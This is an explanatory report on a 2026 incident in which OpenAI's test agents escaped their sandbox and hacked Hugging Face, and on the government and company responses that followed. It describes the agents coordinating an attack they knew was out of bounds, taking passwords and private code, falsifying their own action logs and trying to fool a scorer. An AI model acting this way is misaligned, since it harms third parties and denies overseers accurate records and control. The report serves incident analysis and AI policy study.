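On 10 July an agent found working access keys for Hugging Face accounts and posted them on the message board. Early the next morning an agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal confidential data, and hundreds of others stopped their own tasks to join in. By that afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's machines, and within 13 hours they had gone from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access in several others. They ran code on 41 data-processing servers, took passwords and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories.

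Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face's log recorded more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running all at once, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face cut off the others on 13 July.

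Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI had let them read the agents' messages and recorded reasoning.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI (2026) first said, on 21 July, that the agents had broken into Hugging Face's database to get the test solutions. The outside investigators thought this was mostly wrong. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they had little need for the solutions. They did not submit these flags because they expected the scoring program to read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained by forbidden means.

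Much of the work on the board therefore went into ways of fooling the scorer. Some agents reasoned that Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scoring worked, and their search for those records led to the attack. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that worried the agents, so they could have passed with the flags they already had.

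One agent sent out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. When an experiment was likely to ruin the score of whichever agent ran it, this agent recruited others that were nearly out of time. Agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the others on the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

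This account of the motive comes partly from records that some of the agents tried to alter. At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in changing the logs of their own actions, and about 7 per cent falsified some entries to show commands other than the ones they had run. The falsified entries that investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

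### Five days without a culprit

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with automated monitoring that uses AI models to pick out serious alerts. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. OpenAI had switched off the same kind of filters for the agents. Hugging Face finished the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

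Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish, but the company did not know which model the system used. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards had been bypassed or an unrestricted one with downloadable weights. The company had found no tampering with the public models on its platform and had informed law enforcement.

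The next day OpenAI, unaware that its agents were the intruders, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents running ExploitGym that were now breaking into OpenAI's own research computers, and responders began stopping the test that evening. On 20 July responders found access keys for Hugging Face among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same keys, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

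OpenAI made the connection only because its agents had also attacked its own systems. Without that intrusion it might have taken much longer, although Hugging Face had the name of the server and would probably have followed it up. As at Forsmark in 1986, the people affected raised the alarm before those responsible did, but here those responsible did not know what had happened.

Late in July, Hugging Face published a 23-page technical report, and Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on OpenAI to match it. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it had deactivated the research model. The next day it found another version from the same family still running and shut it down. OpenAI gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, in August, and published its full report on 26 August, the same day the outside investigators published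 theirs.

### Why California's law did not clearly apply

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the governor's emergency office, but not to the public, within 15 days of discovering it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says without qualification that the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Arnold and Llerena (2026) are a little less certain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

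The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and the break-in caused none of that. The fourth has several conditions, all of which must hold:

- the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring
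- this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour
- the incident demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe

KQED's reporter took the second condition to exclude ExploitGym. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. In July, they were unsure whether the agents had deceived anyone. The falsified logs have since strengthened the case for deception, though the agents meant to fool an automated scorer and showed no sign of trying to fool people.

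The condition about catastrophe is the hardest to meet. Models that can hack on their own are more dangerous in general, but this attack caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far less harm than the disasters the law describes. New York and Illinois use the same definition in their laws.

Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires a company to report an incident only if it already shows that a risk has grown, whereas governments want reports so that they can find out whether it has. When a company does have to report, it need provide little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena concede that wider duties could give companies a reason to test less thoroughly, and suggest setting minimum requirements for testing and letting companies combine their reports. OpenAI was not forced to talk to the authorities, but a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had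 been in contact with law enforcement and other government bodies.

### What OpenAI told the European Union

The European Union's AI Act has a simpler rule. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires companies to report "serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act for the most capable models. Filing a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

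OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) considers the incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. The main difficulty is that the Act does not apply to the research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market (MLex, 2026). This exemption does not cover real-world tests, but it is unclear whether it applies when a model escapes from a closed test and reaches the real world by itself.

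GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, which makes it harder for OpenAI to rely on the exemption. The research model did most of the damage but was not on the market. If it had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument that it had no obligations to the AI Office.

By 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's Claude model had also reached the internet during tests and broken into three organisations. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, after all these break-ins.

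OpenAI reported other incidents less consistently. In the spring, thousands of its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report on this, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when OpenAI had sent it, although compliance with the law depends on how quickly a company reports. OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, "RubyGems", but the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

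According to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, the AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about the summer's break-ins were not enough, and sent both companies formal requests. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and preparing possible formal investigations, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

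### Australia and the United Nations

Other governments depended even more on OpenAI to inform them. On 18 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said on 28 July that it was contacting the owners of services whose accounts its models had used, but the Australian government learned of the breach only in September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister had described the direct effects as minor.

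OpenAI also notified UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body. Unlike the IAEA with nuclear accidents, UNCTAD has no duty to pass such a notice on to other governments.

Nobody knows how many similar incidents have gone unreported. As of late July, only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had publicly disclosed agents escaping from tests, according to KQED. It notes that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers does not prove that they had no escapes.

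### Six days at OpenAI

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The company invited them for two days at the end of July and twice more in August, after they pointed out gaps in the data. They read about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, mostly with the help of AI, and estimate that these covered just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

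OpenAI limited their examination to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first messages in May and the intrusion into OpenAI's systems on 19 July. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent another incident. They did not study how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not run the research model themselves because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

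The company could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the work, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, none of the removed material was important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings but admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

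The investigators' strongest criticism of their own work concerns their use of AI. The records were too long for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. These agents made mistakes and sometimes described the attackers too favorably. One summary did not make clear that an attacking agent had deliberately disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught them.

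The report is still much better evidence about the agents' motives than OpenAI's statement of 21 July, because the investigators traced messages back to the agents that wrote them, but it is not evidence about the company's conduct. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims, so the account of the missed alerts is OpenAI's own. The security company CrowdStrike reviewed key findings, but it was working for OpenAI and its lawyers. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers what OpenAI had still not disclosed as much as what it had.

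### The case that it was a security lapse

Some security specialists see the incident mainly as a failure of monitoring and response, a view set out in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). A lot of evidence supports this. OpenAI's staff saw the message board and let the test continue, then restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. Many of the sandboxes had used the same login details for that server. OpenAI accepts that the safeguards on its public products, which it had not applied to these tests, would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

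Better security would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but weak security does not explain why the agents attempted it. Their instructions allowed only one method, and they recognised that the attack was out of bounds. A stronger sandbox would have contained them without removing their tendency to attempt such attacks.

The impossible tasks are a partial excuse, because an agent that can solve its task has less reason to cheat. But agents will also face impossible tasks in ordinary office work. In the earliest attack on the server that OpenAI describes, on 8 May, the agent was trying to fill in a spreadsheet but could not open the files it needed.

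## Government and company responses to the 2026 AI incidents

American officials responded to the break-in at Hugging Face with subpoenas, a lawsuit and a voluntary accord, but by early December 2026 they had passed no new law over it. Pressure grew over the summer as other companies found similar cases. Anthropic and Meta discovered that their models had also reached the internet from closed test environments and broken into companies. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

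The lawyer James Dempsey, of the University of California, Berkeley, listed lawsuits, investigations, bills, pledges and task forces in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, published in October. He suspected a lot of this was churn but thought some of it could have real effects.

### A voluntary review, and export controls

The White House was already working on a framework for evaluating new models when the break-in happened, and Reuters reported on 3 August that it had developed one. According to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, a company can submit a model for up to 30 days of government review before release, and reviewers test how well it can hack. Officials explained the framework to the largest AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August but do not plan to publish it. Senate Democrats asked for a public version, and the Foundation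 for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the text.

This review seems to carry out the executive order that Trump issued in June, so the idea predates the break-in. The review could not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was not preparing to release either of the models involved.

The government can use export controls to force companies to hold back a model. These controls bar companies from supplying certain goods, software or technical data to foreigners without a licence. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, officials have tried several times to restrict access to frontier models on national security grounds, first by designating a supplier as a supply chain risk and later through export controls. The Center cites these attempts as a reason to doubt that the 30-day review will stay voluntary, since a company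 that refuses it may face a compulsory restriction.

Export controls are legally binding, and for a company that wants foreign customers they come close to licensing. But officials have applied them to models case by case, without a general rule. The controls also govern who may use a model, whereas the July agents escaped from a test inside the company that made them.

### The White House accord

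On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page document at the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out what each company promised to do:

- monitor its models during training and deployment, including for hacking or for entering computer systems in unintended ways
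- give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed

The promise to monitor models during training matters most for a case like the one in July, because it covers work inside the companies, which most AI rules leave out.

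The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Asked about misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could act, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Earlier the same day, however, Trump had promised never to stifle the technology's growth.

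Reactions differed on whether the accord was only a first step. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has called for slower development, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both described it as only a start. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. It also quotes two computer scientists at the University of Southern California. Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, while Robin Jia doubted that the country should trust companies to police themselves after the hacking incidents.

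Congress has not filled the gap. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the House's earlier report on AI had become obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Many members of Congress, led by Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, had written to OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the break-ins. Casar had also asked Johnson to schedule hearings with the companies' chief executives. But Trump continues to oppose federal legislation.

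### The first deadlines

The September document had no dates. Trump said that about ten people would oversee the agreement. That job now belongs to the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is named after Trump's order that federal agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, which adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

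On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold the board committee's first meeting.

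Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting gave more weight to an accord that was still nonbinding. That seems fair, because outsiders can now see whether a company has missed a deadline. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company could therefore meet all of its deadlines before anyone outside has examined any of the tests.

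The government's testers may also be less independent than they were. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, is the federal body for AI safety. In November, the Associated Press said in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) that CAISSI officials now also report informally to a White House office. The Kemeny Commission's plan for a single nuclear administrator whom the president could dismiss raised a similar worry. Officials who answer to the White House may act faster, but may find it harder to publish results that embarrass a company the president has praised.

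### California sues OpenAI

State attorneys general acted before the White House and used laws they already had. On 3 August, 15 of them asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in, because it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 20 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September, issued a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November.

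California Attorney General Bonta's main argument in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that OpenAI, not its agents, is responsible for the attack. The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and could behave unpredictably, removed their safeguards, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, so the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how well it controlled its tests.

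The complaint cites two general laws that were not written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Using these laws avoids a difficulty that Fischer and Presta describe in federal criminal law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to do that. Bonta can focus on how the company ran its tests under the nuisance claim.

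The dispute over numbers may matter as much as the break-in. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The complaint's opening does not explain what counts as losing control. Bonta also says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted letters. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its responders found the stolen access keys on 20 July and then told Hugging Face.

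OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers have also had escapes, which supports part of this answer, but similar tests by competitors would not excuse a careless one.

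Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and repay money it obtained improperly. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted only the 80 or so incidents, the penalties would total about $400,000, a trivial sum for a company seeking investment at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. They would be far larger if the court counted each customer who read a misleading statement as a violation. The order to change practices is probably more important, since it could impose the first legally binding conditions on how OpenAI tests its models. It would not bind other developers, though they might follow it to avoid similar lawsuits.

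OpenAI also faces a class action under California's computer fraud law over the break-in. According to Duball, the plaintiffs argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying that its agents acted on their own. The Economist went further and speculated about treating AI developers like the owners of dangerous animals, who in many legal systems must pay for the harm their animals do even if they were careful.

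### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the strictest new American laws on frontier developers. Both take effect at the beginning of 2027, soon after the Hugging Face break-in, but neither was a response to it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, but the legislature's regular session had ended on 31 May, so lawmakers had almost certainly voted before any agent attacked Hugging Face.

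The RAISE Act applies to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline. It will also be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The White House accord asks companies to hire an auditor more than a year earlier, but the Illinois rule is legally binding.

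California's SB 53 allows 15 days for most reports but only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The new laws in New York and Illinois share SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met it. An identical break-in in January 2027 would come under shorter deadlines in those two states, but OpenAI could still argue that it had nothing to report. The incident exposed this weakness, and the states have not yet corrected it.

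### Australia

The Australian government complained mainly about how slowly it learned that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare data portal. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before emailing a public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government was preparing tougher treatment of AI companies. As of November, the plan had no legal force. The Australian case is the clearest sign that a breach with minor direct effects can still provoke a foreign government, particularly when it involves health records and the company is slow to admit it.

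### Delays at OpenAI

OpenAI slowed down after the break-in, but it decided for itself by how much. It said it was slowing research, improving its security and monitoring more of its internal agents. On 7 August it announced that a model named Astra might be the first to reach "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet new security standards, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a safe release would take longer.

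On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day Altman told CNBC that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". He also said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could make confident decisions about safety.

The same day, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. *The New York Times* also reported that day that executives had dismissed security warnings from staff months before the break-in. Basu notes that the company was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. It introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so Astra's delay lasted a few months at most.

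These pauses put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since competitors could use the time, but they show that a developer can hold back a model without an order from a regulator. Outsiders, however, had little way to judge whether the danger had passed when a pause ended. Anthropic, whose chief executive had argued strongly for a slowdown, went public on 19 November. It had warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose catastrophic risks to humanity and that the autonomy of its models could lead to unpredictable legal claims.

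### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators gained access to OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced on 15 October that six staff of METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the break-in, would have access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners American regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

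OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) describes outside assessors who work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
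| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Publication | No company veto | Independent, but the company may request delays |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions only | Confidential information |

Having a resident evaluator is a considerable improvement on the six days that outside investigators had at OpenAI's offices in the summer, because the evaluator can ask about a strange alert on the day it appears. OpenAI's staff missed or misjudged several such alerts between May and July.

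METR and the other evaluators are in a weaker position than bank examiners, however. Examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. The evaluators have access by agreement with the companies, and no law requires either company to renew it. They also cannot stop a test. Their influence comes mainly from what they publish, so the rules on redaction and delay matter more than the number of evaluators.

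### Washington and Beijing

In September, the United States proposed to China what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). American officials also announced plans for an incident line between the two governments before President Xi Jinping met Trump in Washington later that week.

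Accounts of what they settled differ. Rugaber and colleagues reported that the countries had agreed during the visit to establish a channel for AI incidents. But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, point out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Both accounts can be true if the channel is an understanding between officials with no signed text. A few days later Trump sounded unenthusiastic, saying he had not wanted to do anything with China because the United States was ahead.

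The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China's account was that both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent added that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

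The written results of the two summits included no binding duty to notify, no deadline and no definition of an incident. A telephone line without these can still help in a crisis, because each side knows whom to call. But each government remains free to decide whether an escaped agent concerns the other. The line also covers only two countries, so it would not alert Australia, whose Medicare portal an American company's agent had breached, or any other third country.

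### The United Nations panel

The most detailed international response came from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United Nations General Assembly had created the panel in August 2025, almost a year before the break-in, and appointed its 40 members. On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first single-topic brief, on the Hugging Face incident. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had occurred together in a real system.

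The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) summarises two explanations of the incident. The immediate one is that people neglected basic security, and safeguards are not improving as fast as the models. The panel was more worried by evidence that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Strengthening a safeguard may not be enough if agents can understand it and plan around it.

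The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. It recommended adapting practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, but warned that these might not be enough for more capable agents. It also suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across borders.

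None of this is binding. The panel's mandate is to inform governments without telling them what to do, and it excludes military AI. The panel's main contribution is an account of the incident that governments without AI laboratories can use and that does not come from OpenAI, an American official or a party to a lawsuit.

### No licence, treaty or national halt

By early December 2026, no government had responded to the incidents by requiring a licence to develop AI, signing a treaty or halting AI development. China has required companies to register public generative AI services with its internet regulator since 2023, but that rule mainly concerns the content these services produce. The European Union's AI Act imposes safety and reporting duties on the largest developers but does not require them to get permission to train a model.

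Some American politicians have proposed stronger measures. A Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan wanted an agency that would approve AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause development. Neither proposal has become law.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, is more modest. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down an AI system. That might help in a worse incident, but it would have done little in July. OpenAI's staff let the test continue because they did not understand what the agents were doing, and once they did, the company could switch the agents off.

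## What the accidents and the AI incident have in common, and where they differ

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did far less damage than any of the three reactor accidents, and by early December it had led to fewer rule changes.

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Half the core melted; few cancer deaths, if any | 31 deaths within months; estimates of later deaths vary widely | Three cores melted; about 160,000 people fled; over 2,300 deaths linked to the evacuation | No injuries; agents took passwords, internal data and four code repositories |
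| Who detected it | Plant staff | Plant staff, then Swedish monitors | Plant staff | Hugging Face, the victim |
| Delay before outsiders learned of it | About three hours | About 68 hours | Hours | Nine days until OpenAI told Hugging Face |
| Domestic rules | NRC action plan; ten-mile evacuation plans | Changes to Soviet reactors and their operating rules | New Japanese regulator; compulsory upgrades; American and European reviews | No new law; voluntary White House accord |
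| International agreement | None | Conventions on notification and assistance | Voluntary action plan; non-binding Vienna Declaration | None binding |
| National exits | Sweden, by a deadline it missed | Italy | Germany, Taiwan; Swiss ban on new reactors | None |

The amount of harm an accident caused is a poor predictor of the response to it. Three Mile Island killed few people, if any, but led to a thorough overhaul of American nuclear licensing. The two treaties followed Chernobyl, the only accident that sent heavy fallout into other countries. Most of the decisions to abandon nuclear power after Fukushima were made in places its radiation barely reached, and they had older political roots.

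OpenAI's agents also crossed borders in 2026, reaching a German wiki and an Australian health portal. Governments adopted both 1986 conventions within five months of Chernobyl, while almost five months have now passed since the break-in without a treaty. But the NRC took 14 months to publish its full action plan, and Japan took 18 months to open its new regulator, so the last column may still change.

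### Forsmark and Hugging Face

People at Forsmark in 1986 and at Hugging Face in 2026 noticed problems on their own premises that someone else had caused. The Swedes narrowed the source to a few Soviet sites within hours, because fallout contains evidence of where it came from.

Hugging Face had a full log of the attack but could not tell from it which model was responsible. According to the legal publication Lawfare, its staff suspected a frontier developer because the attack was so sophisticated. They were right, but Cameron points out in *The five-day gap* that a suspicion does not establish who was responsible. An intruder with a stolen key looks much like the key's owner. OpenAI found that the agents had also relayed some of their traffic through someone else's account.

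This difference makes it easier for a developer to hide an accident. The Soviet government could not have concealed Chernobyl for long, but a developer might conceal an intrusion indefinitely, and there is no public network for detecting stray agents comparable to Europe's air filters. A duty to report therefore matters more for AI than for reactors, because other countries are less likely to find out on their own.

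It also increases the risk of blaming the wrong party. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police as it would any other attack. If the target had been a power grid or a defence ministry, officials might have suspected a hostile state. Cameron adds that many of a victim's decisions, such as whom to notify and which insurance policy applies, depend on who attacked it, and that the victim may have to make them before it knows who did.

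Tracing fallout has limits too. In 2017 scientists followed the ruthenium cloud back to the southern Urals, and Russia still denied any accident.

### A reactor stays where it is

A damaged reactor is easy to find but hard to switch off, because its fuel goes on producing heat. An agent, by contrast, stops when its developer stops the computers it runs on, as OpenAI did in July. But fallout generally thins out with distance, while an agent in California can reach a server in Canberra as easily as one next door, so planners cannot draw a ten-mile zone around it.

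The off switch works only while the developer has the sole copy of the weights. In that case a government can have a model withdrawn completely, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Kahn and Forlini, the government acted after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards.

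No government could do the same to GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to analyse the attack, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford told Kahn and Forlini that he expected governments to restrict open models with strong hacking skills. He thought this would oblige governments to defend people who could no longer use those models to defend themselves.

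Some researchers compare the chips that run AI models to uranium, since both are physical things that a government can track. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that supporters of this comparison accept that chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and that the spread of finished weights has no direct nuclear parallel. An incident like July's is easier to stop than a meltdown, but an escape in which the weights left the company could be much harder to stop, and the three reactor accidents offer little guidance on that case.

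### What a licence would cover

A reactor licence covers a particular company running a particular reactor on a particular site. This combination lasts for decades, so a regulator can judge all three together. In AI, different companies can run the same model in different data centres.

The European Union's AI Act focuses on models, and presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). This threshold is easy to apply, but a model's size is only a rough guide to its danger. The American government also focused on a model when it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released it widely on 9 July after talks about its safeguards. At the time, agents running on the same model were taking part in the hacking test that went wrong. The voluntary government review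 did not cover that test, and a licence for releasing models would not have covered it either.

Licensing the company would fit the July case better, since many of the failures were in its procedures. Workloads shared a login, and staff who saw the message board let the test continue. The blogger aashishreddy favours this approach because nuclear regulators license operators instead of individual components, and suggests that insurers could assess a developer's monitoring and internal governance in the same way.

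The part of AI development that most resembles a reactor is the data centre. It is large, fixed and hard to hide, and only a few companies make its most advanced chips. But one data centre can serve many customers, and an inspector walking through it could not tell whether its computers were running a dangerous test or an online shop. Controlling data centres would help a regulator find and stop AI development, but not judge whether it is safe. The nearest equivalent to a reactor licence would probably be a licence for the company developing the AI, enforced through control of data centres.

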